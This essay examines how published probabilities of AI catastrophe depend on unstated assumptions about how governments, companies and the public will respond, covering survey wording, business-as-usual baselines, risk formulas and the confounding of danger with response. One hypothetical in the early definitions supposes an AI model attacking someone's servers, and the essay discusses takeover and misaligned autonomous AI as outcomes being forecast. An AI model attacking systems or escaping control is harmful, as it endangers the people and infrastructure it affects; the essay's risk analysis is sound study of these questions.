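# What AI catastrophe estimates assume about how society will react

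## What a probability of AI catastrophe leaves unsaid

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate, usually a percentage, of the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity, drive it extinct or permanently strip it of control over its own future. AI researchers, forecasters and individual writers have published many such estimates, ranging from well under 1% to well over 50%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, and some may come from different expectations, often unstated, about what governments, companies and the public will do once the danger becomes apparent.

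Asteroids are a simpler case of the same difficulty. The chance that a large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth differs from the chance that it hits, because people who saw it coming would probably try to deflect it and might succeed. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued that the right figure for deciding whether to prepare leaves out human action. In his example, if everyone were certain that a deflection would work, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but only because somebody would carry out the deflection, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to prepare one.

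AI risk has no natural baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI. Sharpe suspected that forecasters assume, without saying so, that AI systems grow more capable while safety work stands still. He thought this unrealistic, since companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a product. People also cause climate change, but its path without mitigation is fairly well defined, because firms have little reason to care about their emissions without an incentive to cut them. Sharpe concluded that probabilities are useless for thinking about AI catastrophe, but that goes too far. Without a natural baseline, forecasters have to choose one and state it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this by asking 272 experts about the same risks with and without added mitigations, and the answers differed.

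Here, a *response* means action that governments, developers or the public take because a danger has become apparent. A company that halts a training run because its previous model attacked someone's servers is responding in this sense, but one that debugs its chatbot so that customers will pay for it is not.

### The arithmetic

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Write D for the disaster and R for a response. Then P(D|R), read "the probability of D given R", is the chance of disaster supposing that the response comes, and P(D|not R) is the chance supposing that it does not. The law of total probability connects these two to the plain, overall chance of disaster:

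P(D) = P(D|R)P(R) + P(D|not R)P(not R)

The overall chance of disaster is an average of the chance with a response and the chance without one, each weighted by how likely that case is. It therefore always lies between the two.

A hypothetical forecaster thinks catastrophe is 20% likely if society doesn't respond and 2% likely if it does, and she puts the chance of a response at 70%. Her overall probability is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.3, or 7.4%. If a journalist asks her for the chance of an AI catastrophe, she could honestly say 20% or 7.4%, depending on whether she takes the question to assume no response. A colleague who finds the technology much less alarming puts catastrophe at 8% without a response and 2% with one, but he has little faith in governments and gives a response only a 10% chance. His total is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.9, which is also 7.4%. A survey that recorded only their totals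 would show them agreeing, even though she thinks AI is more dangerous than he does and is much more confident that society will respond.

Real responses vary in timing and strength, so a single yes or no cannot describe them. The formula can include a term for each case, but each term adds assumptions that a forecaster may leave unstated.

### Who produces the estimates

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking knowledgeable people for their probabilities, because a rate can't be calculated from past AI catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says expert surveys capture the beliefs of people who know the technical work directly. It also warns about sample selection and how strongly a question's wording can affect the answers.

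The most quoted surveys are those of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led them, and her *FAQ* for AI Impacts lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. The question set no time limit. The team invited nearly 20,000 researchers and kept 1,580 respondents for analysis.

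Forecasting tournaments involve fewer people and ask more of each. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions. Participants argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over several months. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

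The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts from the institute's standing panel, made in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 at 2%. That forecast rises to 10% if AI progresses rapidly.

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

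If the report is right, Williams's number is the only one of these individual estimates that comes with an assumption about response. In the notation above, it is P(D|not R). We can't tell from it how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, so his overall estimate could be close to 70% or far below it.

### The wording of the questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey and prints the extinction questions next to the results, which makes this the round to check closely. The survey covered 2,778 researchers and used three versions of the question, with each respondent seeing at most one. The first asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or leave it with an equally lasting and serious loss of power. The second replaced "future AI advances" with human inability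 to control future advanced AI systems. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively, and the means were 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%.

None of the three sentences mentions regulation, a pause, extra safety work or any other reaction. A plain question about what will happen most naturally calls for a best guess that takes such reactions into account, and many respondents probably answered it that way. But a respondent who took the question to be about how dangerous AI is could just as well have assumed that the field would carry on as it was, and the survey gives no way to tell which reading a respondent used.

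Oddly, the second question drew a higher median than the first, even though it covers only loss of control, which is just one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the phrase "human inability to control" led people to picture a world in which attempts at control had already failed. If that guess is right, a few words unintentionally changed how people imagined society would respond.

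Elsewhere in the same survey, the researchers did state an assumption. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." They gave no such instruction when asking for the date at which machines could take over every occupation. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible cause they mention is that respondents may have expected major disruption to science, which only the first question excluded. The questions also differed in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the instruction. It is also unclear whether a government-imposed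 pause would count as a "major negative disruption."

Another question in that survey asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, which rules out society never building it. Respondents then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the first extinction question, even though ruling out a ban would be expected to raise the estimate. The question's format seems to have affected the answers more than respondents' beliefs about bans did.

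The tournament question asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by each of three dates. Its wording also included nothing about how society would respond. The organisers attached fuller details, so the wording alone doesn't establish what participants were supposed to assume. At least some participants did consider society's reaction in their written reasons. Hadshar lists teams arguing that humans would defend themselves, that people would keep AI away from critical systems because handing them over would look risky, and that regulation would reduce the danger. Others argued that efficiency would outweigh this caution and that regulation would fail. So the 0.38% and 3% estimates very likely reflect some expected response, but nobody recorded how much.

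After the tournament, the institute asked some conditional questions, including one that supposed artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour) would arrive by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. This condition concerns the technology, as do the 2026 panel's conditions of slow and rapid progress. Panel members still considered how society would react. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some expected warning events to bring protective rules before the deaths reached a tenth of humanity.

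The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel about one particular response. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That figure is a rough P(R), but the published summary contains no forecast of catastrophe with or without such a restriction, so a reader cannot fill in the rest of the formula.

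People sometimes add a condition when they repeat the answer to a question that had none. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, described the AI Impacts median as about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone "if we keep building it". The 2023 question did not include that condition, and it covered a broader outcome than death.

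*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard. The organisers adapted the first AI Impacts question, adding a parenthetical that included the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper lists the new word as only one likely cause of the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a different population, answers given in bands and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Because all of these changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the new word.

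### Who needs to know

Someone ranking risks needs every estimate to rest on the same assumption about how society will respond. The tournament's superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, nearly twice their figure for AI. Much of the response to nuclear weapons, such as treaties and hotlines, already exists. A forecaster who assumes the world will carry on as it is will count that response but leave out most of the response to advanced AI, which is still to come. Changing the assumption could therefore change the AI figure a lot and the nuclear figure only a little, perhaps enough to reverse their order. Comparing the tournament's figures with the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 raises the same problem, and his estimate also uses a different outcome and date.

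A policymaker can make the asteroid mistake. Suppose a minister hears the first forecaster's 7.4%, finds it tolerable and cancels the planned safeguards. If the forecaster was counting on those safeguards as the response, her estimate without them may be nearer 20%. (The gap between 20% and 2% may not measure what the safeguards achieve, since a response may be more likely in worlds where the danger is greater or easier to see.) Grace and colleagues also caution that AI researchers may lack "expertise in non-technical factors" that shape the course of AI, which surely include how legislatures behave. A minister might sensibly rely on AI researchers for the technical risk and on people who study governments for the chance of regulation, but she can't do that with a single percentage that combines the two.

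Averaging these estimates makes them harder to interpret. Suppose two experts both hold the first forecaster's beliefs in every detail, but one reports 20%, the risk if society doesn't respond, and the other reports 7.4%, the overall risk. Their average, 13.7%, measures neither risk, and their different answers suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. A bigger sample reduces the noise from who happened to answer, but each of the AI Impacts respondents still had to decide alone what to assume. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Part of the jump in the median may be rounding, since people tend to answer in fives and tens. Researchers may also have come to think AI more dangerous, or lost some confidence that anyone would act, but a single percentage from each of them isn't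 enough to tell which.

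## Risk without a response, risk with one, and the overall best guess

Toby Ord, the philosopher behind the 10% figure for AI, is unusual in having given more than one estimate of the same danger and explained why they differ. His book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, counting all sources of risk, from asteroids to AI. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said the figure was his best guess about what will happen and "not a business as usual estimate". If people carry on mostly ignoring these risks while their technology grows more powerful, he thinks the chance is about one in three. If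 they made a serious effort to reduce the risks, he thinks they could remove nearly all of the danger.

Ord can hold all three numbers without contradicting himself, because each answers a different question.

A *business-as-usual estimate* is the probability of catastrophe if present practices continue and nobody adds further mitigation. It is P(D|B), where D is the catastrophe and B is business as usual. Ord's one in three is one such estimate.

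A *response-conditional estimate* is the probability of catastrophe given that a stated response r occurs, written P(D|r). A forecaster has a separate estimate for each response anyone can describe, from a new testing rule to a worldwide ban. Ord's "nearly zero" is an estimate of this kind, though he described the response only loosely.

An *all-things-considered estimate* is the forecaster's best guess, taking into account every response society might make, including none. It is the unconditional probability P(D), the weighted average from the previous section, with one term for business as usual and one for each possible response. Ord's one in six is an example.

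The business-as-usual estimate is the risk a forecaster would expect on learning that no response came, and the response-conditional estimate is the risk they would expect on learning that one did. Both can differ from the imposed probability, which is the risk if someone intervened from outside to cause or prevent the response.

Even three published numbers don't show how likely each level of response is. Ord's one in six would follow if he gave even odds to no response (a one in three risk) and a complete one (zero risk), but also if he were sure of a half-hearted response that halves the risk. His own comparison is closer to the second case. He likened business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said we will probably remove one. The difference matters to anyone planning to help, because the first case calls for making sure a response happens and the second for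 strengthening one that is already expected.

The definitions don't require the business-as-usual estimate to be the highest of the three. If one country's ban pushed AI development to a less careful country, the risk given that response could exceed the risk without it.

Ord preferred to publish the all-things-considered number because people normally use "probability" to mean a best guess. He acknowledged that one in three might be the better headline figure, since it is roughly the amount of risk that people could remove by acting well, but he decided against it because "business as usual" is hard to define.

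### What counts as usual

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord whether business as usual meant continuing roughly the present level of effort rather than making none. He agreed, but pointed out that staying at the same level and continuing on the same trajectory are different assumptions.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of a field's 10,000 researchers work on safety, and that the field will double in size in three years. If policy and safety staffing freeze today, the same 300 people will make up 1.5% of the field. If safety keeps its present share, there will be 600 of them, or 3%. If the safety workforce has been growing by 40% a year and continues to, there will be about 820, or just over 4%. A forecaster could call any of these business as usual, but each implies a different probability of catastrophe unless safety research is useless. If people joined safety research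 because they had begun to worry about AI, a forecaster who extends the 40% growth trend is also assuming some societal response, namely that more people will become worried and act on it.

A law that has passed but takes effect in two years raises a different problem. A forecaster who holds companies' current behavior fixed leaves it out, while one who holds current law fixed lets it take effect on schedule. The Congressional Budget Office, which projects the US government's finances, has a long-standing rule for this. It generally builds its baseline on current law, so a tax cut with a set end date expires in the baseline even when Congress is widely expected to renew it. A "current policy" baseline keeps today's tax rates instead. The choice was disputed in 2025, when Congress extended expiring tax cuts from 2017. The extension added trillions of dollars to projected deficits under the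 current law baseline, but nothing under the current policy baseline.

Neither baseline is a prediction, and the Budget Office doesn't present its own as one. AI forecasters could also say whether their baselines include scheduled laws. They would still need an assumption about enforcement, because a law can take effect on time but change very little.

Risk managers call the risk before any controls *inherent risk* and the risk that remains once the controls are working *residual risk*. The overall best guess can be matched with residual risk, but business as usual can't be matched with inherent risk, because it keeps every safeguard that already exists. It is the residual risk under today's controls. Inherent risk would mean imagining AI companies with no safety testing, no security staff and no fear of lawsuits, which is closer to the "nothing at all" that Koehler set aside. A risk register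 that reports inherent risk for AI will therefore show a higher number than a business-as-usual forecast, even if the same person made both.

Some forecasters hold only one kind of response fixed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, wrote a poll for AI and policy experts that does this with regulation. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks for four probabilities and opens every statement with "Assuming no structural and relevant regulatory change in our society". P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price that a midsize company could afford. Given that, P_B is the chance that someone deliberately instructs such a system to do something catastrophic, and P_C is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that existing defences then protect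 us. The risk is approximately

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of dangerous instruction occurs, assuming the two are independent. Bengio supplies no values. With illustrative values of 50%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.4, or 8.8%.

Bengio describes the result as the risk in a status-quo scenario where society doesn't take the danger seriously far enough ahead of time. This is a natural estimate to use when arguing for regulation, because it shows the risk if there is none. But the scenario excludes only regulation. Companies could still respond by voluntarily abandoning dangerous projects, and a poll respondent could reasonably lower P_B or P_C to account for that. Bengio also says that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost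 as much. This uses the same formula to estimate the risk with a response, relative to the risk without one.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, gave an estimate that excludes only the efforts of longtermists. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and many of them work on AI risk for that reason. In an interview, Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans at about 10% if longtermists do nothing about it. In the online discussion that followed, he gave an overall estimate of about 5%, which he called "very made up".

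Shah's 10% estimate leaves out longtermists' efforts but includes the response of governments, companies and other researchers. He expects that whenever a decision is important enough, many people with different perspectives, longtermists among them, will weigh in, raise most of the relevant considerations and push towards caution. A business-as-usual estimate, which would hold everyone's effort at its current level, would presumably have been higher.

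He also gave two estimates for cases where longtermists do more than he expects. If they made a surprisingly large effort, the risk might still be one in 25 or one in 30, because extra work brings diminishing returns. If their efforts were very successful, it might fall to one in 1,000. So the estimated risk can differ by a factor of more than thirty depending on whether the condition is that people try hard or that they succeed.

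Shah later grew more pessimistic about a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He raised his estimate of the risk without longtermists by about five percentage points, to roughly 15%, and his overall estimate by about four, to roughly 9%. Longtermist work halved the risk in his original numbers, but it removes only a fifth of the risk he added, perhaps because a sudden jump would leave little time to do anything useful. The rise in his overall estimate from 5% to 9% doesn't show that he had also become less hopeful about how much this work could help.

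### What published estimates assume

Few people explain their estimates as fully as Ord and Shah. Aird (2020) compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates and warned its users that it is often hard to know what conditions an estimator had in mind. He separated conditional estimates from unconditional ones, but his example of a condition was a hazard, the occurrence of a nuclear war, rather than a response to one. Next to Ord's estimate of one in six, he quoted Ord's warning that the figures are imprecise, but not Ord's statement that he had allowed for efforts to reduce the risks and that his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher.

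A summary can also leave out a condition that appears in the quotation it relies on. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, an online collection of public figures' views, classes Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as "almost certain", but it quotes a 2023 talk in which he said that we are all going to die "if we actually try to" build artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. If he gave such a moratorium a 40% chance of holding for good, his overall estimate would be about 60%, even though he is nearly certain of extinction without it.

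*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Ord's 10% estimate for AI also factors in the chance that nobody builds such a system. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty should be compared with the 20%, since both describe what happens after somebody builds the system. The match is only partial, because Ord's 20% allows for whatever safety work people complete before such a system exists, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume methods close to today's.

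Ajeya Cotra, another AI risk researcher, stated her condition just as prominently in the title of a 2022 essay, "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover." This is close to a business-as-usual claim, with "likely" in place of a percentage, and it leaves her free to believe that developers will adopt the countermeasures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attaches a similar condition to dates rather than to a probability of catastrophe. It assumes in its 2026 timelines that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who uses them to estimate that probability has ruled out a deliberate slowdown, perhaps without noticing.

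VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* describes an October 2023 exchange of posts between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who share a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton was alarmed, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that technology leaders exaggerate the danger. Asked about the risk without strong regulation, LeCun judged it much smaller than that from most other things that could wipe out humanity, because "we have agency in this". He expects other people, presumably the engineers, to keep the risk low without regulators, so it would be a mistake to read his answer as an estimate of the risk without any response.

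Hinton's better-known figures have no such condition. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a 2024 statement in which he put the existential threat at more than 50%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) cites his estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. The gap could reflect different assumptions about society's response, but it could also arise because the figures describe different outcomes and the higher one has no time frame.

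Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade is ambiguous. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said in the same statement that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He may have meant that the risk exceeds 10% if nobody finds a plan or, much worse, that it exceeds 10% even after allowing for the chance that somebody does.

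The table sorts these estimates by what their authors said about society's response. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave their figures in 2023 interviews.

| Who and when | Estimate | Stated assumption about response | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6, all risks, within a century; 10% for AI alone | Likely responses included | All-things-considered |
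| Ord, 2020 | About 1 in 3, all risks, within a century | People mostly go on ignoring the risks | Business-as-usual |
| Shah, 2020 | About 5%, later 9% | None removed | All-things-considered |
| Shah, 2020 | About 10%, later 15% | No action by longtermists | One group's effort removed |
| Bengio | Formula only | No structural and relevant regulatory change | Business-as-usual for regulation |
| Cotra, 2022 | "Likely" | No specific countermeasures | Close to business-as-usual |
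| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods | Conditional on prevention failing |
| LeCun, 2023 | Below most other causes of extinction | No strong regulation | One response removed |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | Not stated | Unclear |
| Hinton, cited in 2025 | 10–20% within three decades | Not stated | Unclear |
| Christiano, 2023 | 10–20%, AI takeover with many or most humans dead | Not stated | Unclear |
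| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25%, catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated | Unclear |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10%, extinction within a decade | Not stated | Unclear |

Like the survey answers, the figures in the "unclear" rows are probably overall best guesses, but a reader can't be sure. Hardly any two people who stated a condition chose the same one, so even the careful estimates aren't directly comparable.

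### Why an estimate falls

The same ambiguity affects changes in estimates over time. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave climate change a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Several years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that this risk had fallen. He gave no new number because he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. His two reasons for the fall are of different kinds.

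Climate scientists use a set of standard pathways for how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and many of the direst predictions rest on the worst of them, RCP 8.5. Ord says it is now clear that the world is instead heading somewhere between the lowest two of the original four pathways. He attributes this to people responding to the threat and bringing emissions below what business as usual would have produced.

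The other reason is climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet warms if the carbon in the atmosphere doubles from its pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote the book, the UN's climate panel gave a two-thirds chance that the figure was between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That left about a one in six chance of a higher figure, which accounted for much of the existential risk. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a 95% chance that the figure is below 5°C. The estimate changed because scientists learned that the worst cases had been less likely all along, not because anyone did anything to the climate. Ord calls this kind of change evidential, and calls a change that comes from acting on the climate causal.

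An evidential change like this one lowers all three kinds of estimate, because extreme warming becomes less likely whatever people do about emissions. A causal change affects them unevenly. Ord's one in 1,000 already allowed for the responses he expected, so emissions cuts should lower it only to the extent that they exceed what he expected or remove his doubt that people would make them. A business-as-usual estimate falls if it assumes today's practices, which now include the new policies, but not if it still assumes the practices of 2020. Someone who repeats a business-as-usual forecast every few years, each time using current practices, can therefore report a steadily falling risk because of responses the forecast is supposed to leave out.

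The two kinds of change are sometimes harder to separate than Ord's example suggests. He says himself that the emissions pathways were somewhat arbitrary choices, so it was never clear how likely the worst one, RCP 8.5, had been. Some of the good news about emissions may just be that we learned this pathway was improbable from the start. How much of the improvement came from policy matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to keep its climate policies. If policy lowered the risk, dropping the policy could raise it again, while the better knowledge of climate sensitivity will stay.

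Ord found that some developments had raised AI risk and others had lowered it, with no clear change overall. Governments had begun to take extinction risk seriously, which he considered good. The largest technology companies had started racing one another, which he thought would push developers into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop. His overall estimate could account for both changes and stay near 10%. A new business-as-usual estimate made at that point would have had to treat the race, and whatever governments had already put in place, as part of usual practice.

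## How reaction links danger to catastrophe

Governments began to take extinction risk from AI seriously partly because AI systems had become more capable and more alarming. The danger therefore partly causes the response. Greater danger makes a catastrophe more likely, but it also makes people more likely to respond, which makes a catastrophe less likely. An invented model with round numbers shows how this changes the risk calculation, and why a phrase like "the risk if nobody intervenes" can mean two quite different things.

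### Two worlds

Nobody knows how hard it will be to align advanced AI systems, which means making them reliably do what people intend. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard and a 70% chance that it is easy. If it is hard, AI systems misbehave in ways that people notice, and a serious response follows 80% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 60% without a response and 40% with one. If alignment is easy, there is less to notice, and a serious response follows 20% of the time, perhaps after a false alarm. The chance of catastrophe is then 5% without a response and 1% with one.

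| Alignment | Serious response? | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 24% | 40% | 9.6 points |
| Hard | No | 6% | 60% | 3.6 points |
| Easy | Yes | 14% | 1% | 0.14 points |
| Easy | No | 56% | 5% | 2.8 points |

The last column adds up to 16.1%, the forecaster's all-things-considered estimate. The risk is 44% in hard worlds and 4.2% in easy worlds.

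The table also gives the overall chance of a response, which is 24% plus 14%, or 38%. A forecaster who applied that 38% to both hard and easy worlds would be assuming that society's reaction doesn't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. She would get a risk of 52.4% in hard worlds, 3.5% in easy ones and 18.2% overall. Her total would be two points too high because she would count too few responses in hard worlds, where each one cuts the risk by 20 points, and too many in easy worlds, where each one cuts it by only four.

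The size of this error has a simple formula:

error = h(1 − h) × (r_H − r_E) × (b_H − b_E)

Here h is the chance that alignment is hard, r_H and r_E are the response rates in hard and easy worlds, and b_H and b_E are the amounts by which a response cuts the risk in each. With the model's numbers, the error is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.16, or about 0.02. If a response cut the risk by the same number of percentage points in both worlds, the error would be zero. If a response cut the risk in hard worlds only from 60% to 58%, assuming that danger and response are independent would make the estimate slightly too low. So ignoring the link between danger and response makes a forecast too pessimistic only if people respond more in the worlds where a response cuts the risk more.

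Published models of AI risk can hide this link. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to catastrophe into stages. The first is the arrival of transformative AI, which outperforms people at every economically valuable task (p₁). The AI then takes over the most important decisions (p₂). Its goals are either misaligned from the start (p₃) or go wrong later in a system that can't correct them (p₄). The total is

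p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With 50% for every stage, this comes to about 19%. The formula has no separate term for a response, although Growiec and Prettner say that the prospects for alignment depend greatly on what people do today. A ban would lower p₁, and more safety research would lower p₃. The algebra is sound as long as each probability is conditional on the stages before it, which is easy to forget. This means p₃ should be the chance of misalignment in worlds where people chose to build the system. If people tend to stop building when they discover that alignment is hard, p₃ is lower than the chance that alignment is hard, and a forecaster who uses the higher number will overstate the total.

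### Seeing a response and causing one

Houses with fire engines outside burn down more often than other houses, because people send fire engines to burning houses. Similarly, in the two-world model, a serious response is more likely in a hard world. If the forecaster learns only that a serious response has happened, the chance that she is in a hard world rises from 30% to 63%, and her estimate of the risk rises to 25.6%. If she learns only that no response came, the chance of a hard world falls to just under 10%, and the risk falls to 10.3%. Catastrophe is therefore about two and a half times as likely given a response as given none, even though a response lowers the risk in both worlds. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

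The absence of a response is good news here only because people usually respond when there is something to worry about. Preventing them from responding would make catastrophe more likely. If an outside intervention blocked every response without changing the difficulty of alignment, the imposed probability of catastrophe would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or 21.5%. If it instead guaranteed a response in every world, the imposed probability would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 1%, or 12.7%.

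The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, distinguishes *seeing* that something is the case from *doing* something to make it so. He writes the second with a "do" operator. With D for disaster and R for a response, the two calculations are

P(D|R) = P(D|R, hard)P(hard|R) + P(D|R, easy)P(easy|R) = 25.6%

P(D|do(R)) = P(D|R, hard)P(hard) + P(D|R, easy)P(easy) = 12.7%

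They differ only in the weights, because seeing a response changes the probability that alignment is hard, while imposing one doesn't. The second equation is valid here because difficulty is the only *confounder* in the model, meaning the only thing that influences both the response and the catastrophe. In real life there would be others, such as how competent the government is.

Vitamin D is a medical example of the same gap. Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. In randomised trials, where researchers decide who takes the vitamin, it seems to reduce deaths only slightly, if at all.

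The forecaster therefore has five figures that a journalist could print as her estimate of AI risk.

| Question | Answer in the model |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | 16.1% |
| How likely is it if we learn that society responded? | 25.6% |
| How likely is it if we learn that society did not respond? | 10.3% |
| How likely would it be if someone guaranteed a response? | 12.7% |
| How likely would it be if someone prevented any response? | 21.5% |

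"Conditional on no intervention" could refer to either 10.3% or 21.5%. Mathematicians would normally use the phrase in the first sense, but most people arguing about policy probably mean the second. In the first sense, the business-as-usual estimate is lower than the forecaster's best guess, which would surprise anyone who thinks of business as usual as the bad case. Ord's business-as-usual estimate was twice his best guess, so he was probably imagining that people fail to act while the danger stays the same. Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown also makes more sense as an imposed probability. The same ambiguity affects relative risks and averages of several experts' estimates.

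The formula for total probability gives the right total only with the "seeing" figures. Weighting 25.6% by the 38% chance of a response and 10.3% by the 62% chance of none gives 16.1%. Weighting the imposed figures the same way gives 18.2%, the same wrong total as assuming independence. A forecaster who estimates how likely catastrophe would be with and without regulation, then weights those estimates by her probability of regulation, will make this mistake unless she thinks regulation is equally likely however dangerous AI turns out to be.

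For someone deciding whether to campaign for a response, the useful comparison is between the best guess of the risk, 16.1%, and the risk if a response were guaranteed, 12.7%. That is a reduction of 3.4 points. The difference between guaranteeing a response and preventing one is 8.8 points, but the best guess already includes 5.4 of those because society is likely to respond without the campaigner's help. For someone who wants to repeal the laws that make a response possible, the relevant figure is the 5.4 points that preventing a response would add to the risk.

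### When progress is fast

A response takes time because people have to notice the problem, agree that it is serious and then act, while the technology keeps improving. Suppose AI progresses so quickly that the response rate in hard worlds falls from 80% to 30%. If nothing else in the model changes, including the difficulty of alignment and the effect of a response, the risk in hard worlds rises from 44% to 54%, and the overall risk rises from 16.1% to 19.1%.

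Among the "seeing" figures, the risk given a response falls from 25.6% to 16.3%, while the risk given no response nearly doubles to 20%. With fast progress, society often fails to respond even when alignment is hard, so the absence of a response is no longer very reassuring. Someone who tracked only the risk given a response would conclude that the situation had improved. The imposed figures stay at 12.7% and 21.5% because speed has changed only how often people respond. If speed also made responses less effective, for instance because regulators had to rush, the 12.7% would rise.

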